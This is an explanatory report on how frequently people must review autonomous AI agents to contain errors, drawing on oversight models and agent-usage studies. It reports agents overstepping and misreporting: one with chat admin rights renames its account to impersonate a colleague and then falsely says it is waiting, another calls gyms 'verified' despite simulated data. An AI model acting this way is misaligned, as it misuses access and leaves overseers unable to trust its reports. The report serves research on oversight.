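# How often people must review autonomous AI agents to catch errors in time

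## What does it mean to match human review to an agent's speed?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, without a person directing each one. It may edit files, send messages, run code or update a company's database. The actions that matter for review are those with outside effects, such as changing a customer record, rather than the agent's additions to its own working notes. Organisations that deploy agents usually keep some form of human review, in which a person inspects what the agent has done or proposes to do and can correct it.

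An agent can do a lot in the time a person takes to read what it has done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The agent then takes many actions between checks, and a mistake may spread before anyone sees it. Matching review to an agent's speed means timing the checks so that a person finds and stops an error while the damage is still small enough to accept or repair.

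### The review loop

Human review is a feedback loop. A person observes what the agent did, judges whether it was right and, if it was not, corrects it by undoing a change, giving a new instruction or stopping the agent. The person then observes what the agent does next, and the loop repeats. The loop fails if any step is missing, and it can also fail if the correction comes late.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs evidence a person can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a practical means of changing the result. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. The reviewer needs the evidence to observe, the time to judge, and the authority and means to correct errors. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats review and intervention as inseparable. For example,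 if a reviewer finds an error in a complete log on Friday but cannot reach anyone able to stop the agent until Monday, the agent keeps working all weekend.

Organisations can arrange the loop in several ways, which differ in what the agent does while the person looks.

- **At an approval gate**, the agent must wait for a yes before it acts. A refused action never happens, so a gate can prevent an error, provided the reviewer recognises it.
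- **In after-the-fact review**, a person inspects actions already taken, while the agent may be continuing. This cannot prevent the first error. It can limit how many more follow, and sometimes repair the damage.
- **In live watching with a stop button**, a person follows the actions as they happen and can halt the agent. The button cannot recall an action that has taken effect. It can prevent a harm that takes several steps to build: if an agent exports a customer list, attaches it to an email and then sends the email to an outsider, the watcher has until the last step to intervene.

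Other papers divide oversight in similar ways. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, distinguishes previewing the whole plan, confirming single steps, and being able to interrupt, pause or take over. A plan preview is also an approval gate, but a coarse one, because a single approval covers many actions and the preview can't catch errors made in carrying out a sound plan.

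Only a gate reliably comes before the action, but an agent with a gate in front of every action would spend much of its time waiting. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that very frequent or hurried approval requests can make the reviews worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that overseeing wears down the capacities it depends on.

### Exposure

The number of actions an agent takes between an error and its correction is the exposure. It is the agent's speed multiplied by the time the error survives:

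exposure = r × (w + L)

Here r is the action rate, the number of actions with outside effects per minute. The wait, w, is the time from the error to the next review. It ranges from zero to T, the review interval, which is the time between the starts of consecutive reviews. The correction delay, L, is the sum of the time a review spends in a queue, the time the person takes to read and decide, and the time it takes to stop the agent.

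L starts at the time of the snapshot under review. If a reviewer opens a log that ends at 10:00 and works on it until 10:06, an error the agent makes at 10:01 isn't in that log, so it has to wait for the next review even though a reviewer was working when it happened.

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's customer database and changes 6 records a minute. A review starts every 30 minutes. No queue forms, and the reviewer needs 6 minutes to read the log, make up their mind and stop the agent. How far an error gets depends on when it happens:

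| | Error just before a review | Average | Error just after a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next review | 0 min | 15 min | 30 min |
| Queueing | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Reading, deciding and stopping | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| Total time | 6 min | 21 min | 36 min |
| Further changes | 36 | 126 | 216 |

The average assumes that errors are equally likely at any moment. The left-hand column shows the minimum exposure. More frequent reviews cannot bring it below 36 changes, because the agent makes that many during the correction delay alone. Queueing can easily become the largest part of that delay. If the log sits in the reviewer's inbox for 20 minutes before anyone opens it, the average rises from 126 changes to 246 and the worst case from 216 to 336.

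These figures are also best cases, because they hold only if the first review after an error finds it. Each miss adds another 30 minutes, or 180 changes. The same number of changes builds up between reviews, so a reviewer who looked at each one within the 6 minutes would have at most 2 seconds per change, with no time left to decide what to do or stop the agent. In practice, the reviewer would have to sample the changes, sort them or rely on a summary.

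Requiring approval for every change would be no easier on the person, who would have to approve one every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour, to keep the agent at full speed. Live watching is much better in theory. The agent doesn't have to wait, and a watcher who takes 20 seconds to notice an error and stop the agent lets only two more changes through, as long as the watcher keeps paying attention.

### Three kinds of error

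Exposure counts actions, and the harm that follows from a given count depends on the error.

With some errors, the damage adds up in proportion to the number of records affected. If the agent swaps the day and month in every date of birth it touches, each wrong record is about as bad as the last. Total damage is then the exposure times the harm per record, so halving the exposure halves the damage. If only one record in ten has a date that the agent can misread, the worst case is about 22 bad records instead of 216. For errors like this, the error growth rate, g, is zero.

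Other errors multiply. Suppose the agent wrongly merges two customers into one, and then uses merged records as a guide to which others belong together. Each bad merge now produces more bad merges, and the damage grows in proportion to the damage already there:

damage after t minutes = initial damage × e^(g × t)

If the damage doubles every 10 minutes, its growth rate g is about 0.07 per minute. The damage reaches 4.3 times its starting level after the average delay of 21 minutes and 12 times after the worst-case 36 minutes. Averaged over all possible moments of error, it reaches about 5.1 times. The average delay understates this figure because the errors that survive longest cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Whether periodic review can contain such an error depends on how much the damage grows between reviews and how much of it each review removes.

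Some errors are single irreversible acts, such as deleting an account that has no backup or sending one customer's file to another customer. The first action does all the harm, whether 2 or 216 further changes follow. Any protection has to come before the act, which is why *Securing Computer-Use Agents* puts a confirmation before irreversible steps and *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work on agents, and points to those whose actions are consequential and irreversible.

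An error can change from one kind to another while it waits. A wrong postal address is a typing mistake until the parcel ships.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that people may be too slow to supervise their machines is decades older than AI agents. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a 1959 lecture. *Science* published a version the next year as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued that even if people eventually understood every machine they built, they might do so long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism no longer mattered. He gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

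Wiener treated human intervention as feedback and argued that the power to change a machine's course is useless without knowing when to use it. Designers of stop buttons still face this problem. He compared it to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In the terms above, this is an error whose damage adds up, with six months between error and correction.

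When a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene before it is complete, Wiener wrote, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He did not ask for quicker supervisors. His readers had nuclear missiles in mind. Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that nuclear bombers gave a president two or three hours before they reached the point of no return, whereas missiles left a few minutes for the decision and nobody could recall them after launch.

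Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the company's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from rules the programmer laid down. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" included. Wiener had mentioned almost the same maxim in his article, as a popular belief he wanted to reject. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, still called the later fears largely unjustified and close to a paranoid obsession, though he also said the computer was a million times faster than the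 brain.

Samuel's objection is strong against the idea of a machine with intentions of its own, but it barely affects the argument from delay. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its programmer specified, yet its owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel is still right that careful instructions can prevent some errors before review has to find them. This applies less to today's agents, because developers train most of their behaviour instead of writing it out rule by rule.

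### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that much writing on AI policy uses interchangeably. Control works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or happens after the event, and it often serves to detect failures, remedy them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. By these definitions, an approval gate is a form of control, and the half-hourly review of finished record changes is oversight. Live watching involves both, since the watching is what they call active oversight and pressing the button is control. They add that any oversight meant to prevent harm also requires control.

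Where the line falls depends on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end, which can be described as a machine plus an outside check or as a single system with a person in the loop. The choice has practical consequences for the database agent. If its changes sit in a holding copy until the reviewer releases them, the reviewer who reads the log every half hour can stop errors before they take effect. If the changes go live at once, the reviewer can only correct errors afterward.

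Manheim and Homewood say that supervision is sometimes impossible, and that having a human in the loop does not show that supervision is working. One failure they describe is a speed mismatch, where harm occurs before a person can understand the problem and react. Fuel injection in a car engine is far too fast for a human supervisor, so engineers fix its limits in advance. The response to bank fraud can be slower because the bank can sometimes still reverse the payment. In the running example, suppose a billing system acts on each changed record 10 minutes after the change. It would act on a wrong record before it was corrected, unless the agent made the error in the last 4 minutes before a review.

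Manheim and Homewood argue that watching an agent change a large body of software in real time achieves little, because even the software's own developers often do not understand what a change will do. They suggest a simple measure of supervision, the product of the coverage, detection and remediation rates. For a single review, this product is close to the catch rate, p, which is the average share of the existing error that the review finds and removes. A reviewer who looks at half the changes, spots 80 percent of the errors among them and repairs 90 percent of those has a catch rate of 36 percent. The average of 126 further changes holds only for a reviewer who catches everything.

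## How fast do agents act, and how do their errors spread between reviews?

The database agent's 6 changes a minute and half-hourly reviews are invented. Real figures are scarce because companies seldom publish how long their agents run unattended. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and mostly concern one product, Claude Code, an agent that writes, edits and runs software on a user's instructions.

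### Time between checks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code's turns last. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and only the very longest are close to the half hour in the example. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

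A person who comes back after 45 seconds can contain most mistakes if they check the agent's work. The end of a turn gives them a chance to do so, but someone who glances at the word "done" and types the next instruction hasn't reviewed anything. Unless the user is watching live, turn length is therefore a lower limit on the review interval, and the true interval could be much longer.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switch to full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping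 in when needed.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The rate also counts an interruption two seconds after an error the same as one twenty minutes after it, although the agent takes hundreds of times as many actions before the later one. Some interruptions don't correct a mistake at all. In 17 percent of them, the user thought Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, while in 32 percent the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.

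The agent often stops to ask the user questions. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and on hard tasks it does so more often than the user interrupts. About 35 percent of its stops are to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11 percent are to seek approval or confirmation before an action. These questions add useful reviews when the agent has doubts, but they don't address errors it hasn't noticed.

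Claude Code users are mostly programmers, so Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls (single uses of a software tool) by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 73 percent of the calls as having a person involved in some way. This is probably an overestimate, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, but an agent making 6 calls a minute with the same share of irreversible calls would take an irreversible action about every 21 minutes, so a half-hourly review would usually come after at least one. The rate also varies widely between agents, because some only read files and others send customers emails that cannot be unsent.

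### Actions per minute

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Instructions led to about 8 actions when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. Experts' instructions also led to more actions than novices' did, about 12 compared with 5.

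Neither study gives a rate per minute. Dividing 10 actions by the 45-second median gives about 13 a minute, but this is probably too high because a few very long turns raise the average duration well above the median. Most actions in such a chain also have no outside effects, such as reading a file, searching, or running a test. The action rate r can therefore be far lower.

One run shows how much lower r can be than the overall action rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. It took 98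 actions in 22 minutes, or about 4.5 a minute, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Counting only those two actions, r was about one every 11 minutes. The database agent makes such changes much more often because its whole job is to change records. Even its r could understate the danger if a single command edited a thousand records.

Both Anthropic studies probably miss the runs with the fewest checks. The expertise study covers only interactive sessions and leaves out automated use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. The autonomy study mentions multi-agent systems that work for hours on their own, but gives no distribution of their run lengths.

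Time horizons, which readers sometimes use to fill this gap, measure how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks and gives agents the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the time those people need for a task that the agent would complete on half its attempts. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. METR now treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,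 reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Today's agents can clearly do long stretches of work alone, but time horizons don't show how long companies leave them alone.

### Short leashes in business

Outside programming, agents in 2025 usually ran only briefly before a person intervened. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68 percent said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent said fewer than five. At the pace of the "Alex Turner" run, ten steps take a little over two minutes.

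The builders chose these limits. In interviews with 20 teams, Pan and colleagues found that 16 used workflows with a fixed sequence of tasks, and that teams restricted their agents' freedom because they could not otherwise make them reliable enough. Most users could also wait, which can leave time for a person to approve an agent's actions. Sixty-six percent of the systems were allowed minutes or longer to respond, and some worked through their requests hourly or overnight.

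These figures describe the second half of 2025. The survey ran from late July to late October, and the teams interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which several generations have since replaced. Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled between late September and early January, so a repeat today would probably find teams letting agents act for longer between reviews, though this data can't show how much longer. The sample is also small and far from random. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents. With 60 answers, chance could move the 68 percent by about 12 points either way. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

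### Independent errors

In the simplest model of how errors build up, each step is a separate chance to go wrong. If an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance falls below 50 percent at 69 steps.

The database agent makes 180 changes in the 30 minutes between reviews. At 99 percent accuracy per change, it makes 1.8 errors per interval on average, and 84 percent of intervals contain at least one. At 99.9 percent accuracy, 16 percent of intervals contain an error, and at 99.99 percent, fewer than 2 percent do. Reviewers of a very accurate agent therefore spend most of their time reading logs that contain no errors.

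Small gains in accuracy per step let agents complete much longer runs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can hide this effect. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes little difference on a single step, but it lengthens the run an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to almost 700. Such an improvement tempts people to lengthen the review interval. If they lengthen it tenfold, they are back to 1.8 errors per interval, and the early errors go uncorrected for ten times as long.

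### An agent's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord carried this reasoning over from steps to time. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task if it has not failed already. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/H)

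Here t is the time the task would take a person, and H is METR's 50% horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. Setting the left-hand side to 0.8 gives the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is H × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32 H. An agent with a one-hour half-life should complete 19-minute tasks four times out of five.

METR's estimates can be used to test Ord's model, because METR also calculates 80% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For o3, the figures are 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Ord's model predicts 80% horizons of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 30 minutes for o3, a ratio of about 0.32, so both are less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies. METR (2026) later fixed a modelling mistake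 that had raised some 50% horizons, which cut recent ones by up to 20%. Cutting GPT-5's 50% horizon by the full 20% and leaving its 80% horizon unchanged would still give a ratio of only 0.23.

The result depends somewhat on who fits the curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a formula that puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less for 19 of the 20 models in the current release, but for only 17 of 32 in the older one. GPT-5's ratio in the older release is 0.29, close to Ord's figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a steady hazard, which is that tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI. The 0.32 H figure is a usable rule of thumb, but it is more often too generous than too strict.

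Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above it. Every model came out below 1, most of them near 0.6, and people came out at about 0.37. In Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that an agent's hazard probably falls during a task. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon, the two models give very different answers about short tasks:

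| | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 44 min | 2 min |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 21 min | 7 sec |
| METR's estimate | 25 min | none |

The right-hand column matters most to reviewers because they need to know how long an agent can work with almost no chance of error. METR doesn't estimate these 99% horizons because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, and he calls such horizons deeply uncertain. An organisation that wants 99% reliability between checks therefore can't get a safe review interval from a published time horizon.

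The hazard may also not fall at all. Zhao points out that a falling hazard in pooled results may only reflect differences between tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a constant hazard of 10 percent a minute and half a constant 1 percent. The average hazard starts at 5.5 percent. After 30 minutes the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the remaining tasks are easy and the average is about 1.6 percent, although no single task got safer. METR's data has this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and is inconsistent on the rest. This matters when deciding whether an agent that has worked well for an hour needs less checking, because that hour may be evidence that the task is easy or may be no guide to the next hour.

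Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, and Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in them. For several leading models, the hazard even seemed to rise. But this interpretation assumes that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested that assumption by having two small open models work through chains of simple sums, using numbers from a list. In a pilot with 100 chains and 8 runs of each, one model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. The other model's success rate fell by over 30 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. Longer lists in the instructions accounted for the largest part of the effect.

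These arithmetic puzzles are very different from an agent's work in a company's systems, but one variation is directly relevant to review. When Zhao gave the first model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. A mid-task review could do the same for an agent if the reviewer correctly confirms the state of the work and the agent restarts from there.

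### Errors that cause more errors

Independent errors add up without compounding, so their growth rate g is zero. The evidence on agents suggests that their errors do compound, giving a g above zero, because an agent keeps working from its own earlier output.

Sinha and colleagues isolated one way errors spread. They gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the models could go wrong only in carrying out the steps. Models became more likely to make mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but having models reason at length before answering reduced it.

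Suppose the database agent's error rate rises from 1 percent per change to 3 percent after its first error. The expected number of errors in a 30-minute interval roughly doubles, from 1.8 to 3.7. Most of the extra errors come late in the interval, so an earlier review would have prevented them. The reviewer would have to remove the mistakes from the agent's working notes as well as the database, since the agent reacts to what it can see.

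It is unclear whether the newest models still self-condition. Reasoning before answering has become common in frontier models, so the effect is probably weaker than in the worst cases of 2025, but it may not have disappeared. Zhao's experiments do not settle the question. Both of Zhao's models reason before answering, and on at least some chains they failed faster in the second half. But Zhao scored each run only up to its first wrong step, and self-conditioning requires an earlier mistake, so something else caused those faster failures.

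Wang and colleagues studied how errors spread in longer, messier runs. They traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming, to the earliest fault that led to each failure. Three of the patterns they counted are relevant to the growth rate: contamination, in which an agent stores something wrong and uses it again; drift, a gradual departure from the task; and cascades, in which one fault sets off others elsewhere in the system. A run can show more than one of these patterns.

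| Pattern | What it might look like in the database agent | Failed runs, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | It notes a wrong merge as fact and relies on it for later merges | 74 |
| Drift | Asked to remove duplicates, it slowly moves on to rewriting addresses | 36 |
| Cascade | A second agent picks up the wrong merge and makes new mistakes with it | 23 |

The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run's length. In an hour-long run, that would put the fault at about minute 11 and the failure some 40 minutes later. A reviewer who checked at minute 30 and looked only for bad results would see nothing wrong. To catch the fault, they would have to compare the agent's plan and recorded facts with the evidence.

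In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how often human annotators would agree with it. As a partial check, they compared its results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of those runs. In 92 of the 95 runs no agent touched a shared or outside system, so the sample provides little evidence about damage to real databases. It also doesn't show how fast errors multiply. A typical fault passed through five recorded hops before the failure, but a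 wrong belief can be repeated five times and still spoil only one answer. Contamination makes exponential growth possible, but the rate depends on how many new errors each old one produces.

### Errors that agents repair themselves

Agents also fix things. A coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and corrects the code, often before the user knows anything was wrong. Self-repair of this kind works against growth:

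g = b − s

Here b is the number of new errors that each existing error produces per minute, and s is the share of existing errors that the agent repairs per minute. In the earlier example of wrongly merged customers, the damage doubled every 10 minutes, so g was about 0.07. With no repair, b equals g, and the damage grows eightfold between half-hourly reviews. If the agent found and undid 5 percent of its bad merges each minute, g would fall to about 0.02, and the damage would grow only 1.8-fold between reviews. If s exceeded b, the damage would shrink even without a reviewer. A modest repair rate can therefore reduce damage more than a modest change in the review schedule, but s is poorly known.

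Wang and colleagues found that agents responded to the error in 34 of the 95 failed runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the error completely, and 4 removed part of it. Typically, an orchestrating agent noticed that the work was looping and ordered a different next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

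None of this gives a value for s, because the sample contains only failed runs and so excludes those in which an agent repaired its mistake and went on to succeed. Even in the failed runs, agents sometimes repaired mistakes. In 11 runs, the fault that Claude identified came later than the mistake that human labellers had marked as decisive, and in most of those 11 the agents had repaired the marked mistake, then failed because of another one.

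The closest figures from real use are in Anthropic's study of expertise, which looks separately at sessions whose transcripts contain solid evidence that something went wrong, such as a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. After adjustment for the kind of work, about 60 percent of these sessions ended in at least partial success for novice users, compared with about 80 percent for intermediate or expert users. By the strictest measure of success, which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests, the figures were 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts.

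So recovery is common if partial success counts, but uncommon if it has to be complete and proven. These rates are for a person and an agent together, so they don't measure how often a deployed agent repairs its own mistakes unprompted. The gap between novices and experts suggests that the person contributes much of the recovery. The rates also count sessions instead of individual errors, and omit repair times and errors that nobody noticed. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but this doesn't measure self-repair either, because fewer mistakes or less attentive users could also explain the fall.

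Until an organisation has measured s for its own agent, the cautious choice is to set it to zero for errors the agent has no independent way of detecting. A coding agent can learn from a failed test that its code is wrong, but the database agent gets no such signal from a bad merge because the merged record looks like a correct one.

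## When does review come too rarely or too late to contain errors?

A bad merge stays in the database until somebody undoes it, so a reviewer who misses it at 10:00 can still catch it at 10:30, but some errors disappear between reviews. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes agents that resolve their own errors during ordinary work on a task, sometimes without acknowledging them. Suppose the database agent runs into a permission problem at 10:05, opens the customer table to everyone in the company, and closes it again at 10:20. A reviewer who inspects the database at 10:00 and 10:30 finds it in order both times, although anyone in the company could have copied the table during those 15 minutes.

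### Sampling and aliasing

Engineers face the same difficulty when they measure a changing quantity at intervals. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem treats the quantity as a sum of waves. If every wave completes fewer than B cycles a minute, then 2B evenly spaced measurements a minute are enough to determine the quantity's value at every moment, including between measurements.

Slower sampling can produce a false pattern, which engineers call aliasing. In old films, a wagon wheel can seem to turn backwards because the camera takes too few frames per turn. Suppose the database agent's error rate rises and falls every 40 minutes, and a reviewer measures it every 30. If the first reading is at the peak, the next is halfway down, the third is at the lowest point, the fourth is halfway again, and the fifth, after two hours, is back at the peak. The readings fit a two-hour cycle that doesn't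 exist. To follow the real cycle, the reviewer would have to measure more often than every 20 minutes. If the cycle lasted exactly 30 minutes, the half-hourly readings would show no change.

A complete log prevents some aliasing, because it records both the opening and closing of the customer table. Aliasing can still mislead a reviewer who looks only at the current state or only at part of the log. With 180 changes per interval, the reviewer probably has to choose which ones to read. If the agent rotates through ten regional lists and the reviewer reads every tenth change, all the changes they read come from one region.

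Choosing the entries at random solves that problem, and random timing can do the same for snapshots. Park and Sahai proved a related result in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, which deals with estimating a system's state from measurements that sometimes get lost. For some systems, regular sampling can make the losses more harmful, and randomly shifting the sampling times removes this effect. Shifting each half-hourly review by up to 5 minutes either way raises the average wait for the next review only from 15 minutes to 15.3. Completely random timing with the same average interval would raise the wait to 30 minutes, because errors are more likely to fall in the long gaps.

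The theorem gives the sampling rate needed to reconstruct a curve, so checking twice as often as errors change won't necessarily catch them in time. Reconstruction uses measurements from after an event as well as before it, so a reviewer could learn exactly what happened at 10:05 but learn it too late. The theorem also assumes exact measurements and a top speed B. An error that begins abruptly has no top speed, because a sudden jump contains waves of every frequency, so strictly no review rate is high enough to satisfy the theorem. In other cases, checking at twice the speed of change would mean far more reviews than necessary. Swapped dates of birth, for example, stay swapped until someone corrects them, so a single check can find them however quickly they appeared.

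### How people watch instruments

In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders tested whether people sample as the theorem prescribes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) describe the experiments in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. For an hour a day over 30 days, five students watched four dials whose pointers moved at random, some faster than others, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with a pointer's bandwidth, the frequency of its fastest movements. The slope was 2.44 looks per cycle, near the theoretical 2. In later experiments with six dials, the slope dropped to 0.61. The students looked at the slow dials more often than they needed to and at the fast ones less often.

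Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial version with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line. The fastest pointer had a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second, so a watcher must look at it 0.96 times per second, or half as often if they can also read its speed. The students looked at it 0.43 to 0.55 times per second, depending on the layout. They looked at the slowest pointer 0.13 to 0.25 times per second, although 0.06 would have been enough.

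The students caught only 31 percent of the slowest pointer's crossings, against about 47 percent or more for each of the others, even though they had looked at that dial at least twice as often as the theorem requires. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counted a crossing as caught only if the student pressed the key within half a second of it. Overall, they caught about half of the crossings. The task was hard, with roughly one crossing a second across the six dials, and some of the hits may have been luck.

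The eye tracker also showed that people don't look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement also drew their attention. Senders had suspected this but could not record eye movements and pointer positions at the same time. The students divided their attention more closely to what the theorem prescribes when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen than when they were at the edges.

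Reading an agent's log is slower and more deliberate than watching pointers, so these percentages don't apply to it. But people reviewing logs probably also tend to look again where trouble seemed close. That makes sense if the last look is a good guide to where the next error will be, but it could leave quiet parts of an agent's work unexamined for a long time.

### A simple model of containment

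Whether a growing error is contained depends on how much of it remains when the next review begins. The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. It assumes that damage grows steadily, the agent keeps working during the review, and each correction takes effect before the next review starts, so L is no longer than T.

The number of wrongly merged customers doubles every 10 minutes. If the 10:00 snapshot contains 10 of them, and the reviewer finds them all and undoes the merges at 10:06, the total has already grown to about 15. About 5 that were not in the snapshot therefore remain, and by 10:30 they have grown to about 27.

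In general, a review sees an amount of damage D. It grows to D × e^(gL) before the correction takes effect, and the correction removes p × D. The remainder grows for another T − L minutes. Each cycle therefore multiplies the damage by

m = e^(gT) − p × e^(g(T − L))

Review contains the error if m is below 1. With a perfect reviewer (p = 1) and a correction delay of 6 minutes, the interval makes all the difference:

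| Review interval | m | 10 bad merges after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 2.7 | about 550 |
| 15 min | 0.96 | about 7 |
| 10 min | 0.68 | almost certainly none |

The reviewer who checks every 30 minutes falls further behind each time, despite finding every error in every snapshot. Reviews every 15 minutes barely contain the error and would take about four and a half hours to halve it. New errors also arrive in the meantime. If each interval adds the same amount of new damage, the total settles at 1/(1 − m) times that amount, where m is the factor by which existing damage changes from one review to the next. The total is about 27 times that amount for reviews every 15 minutes and 3 times for reviews every 10 minutes, so an organisation would want m well below 1.

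Setting m equal to 1 gives the longest interval that can contain the error:

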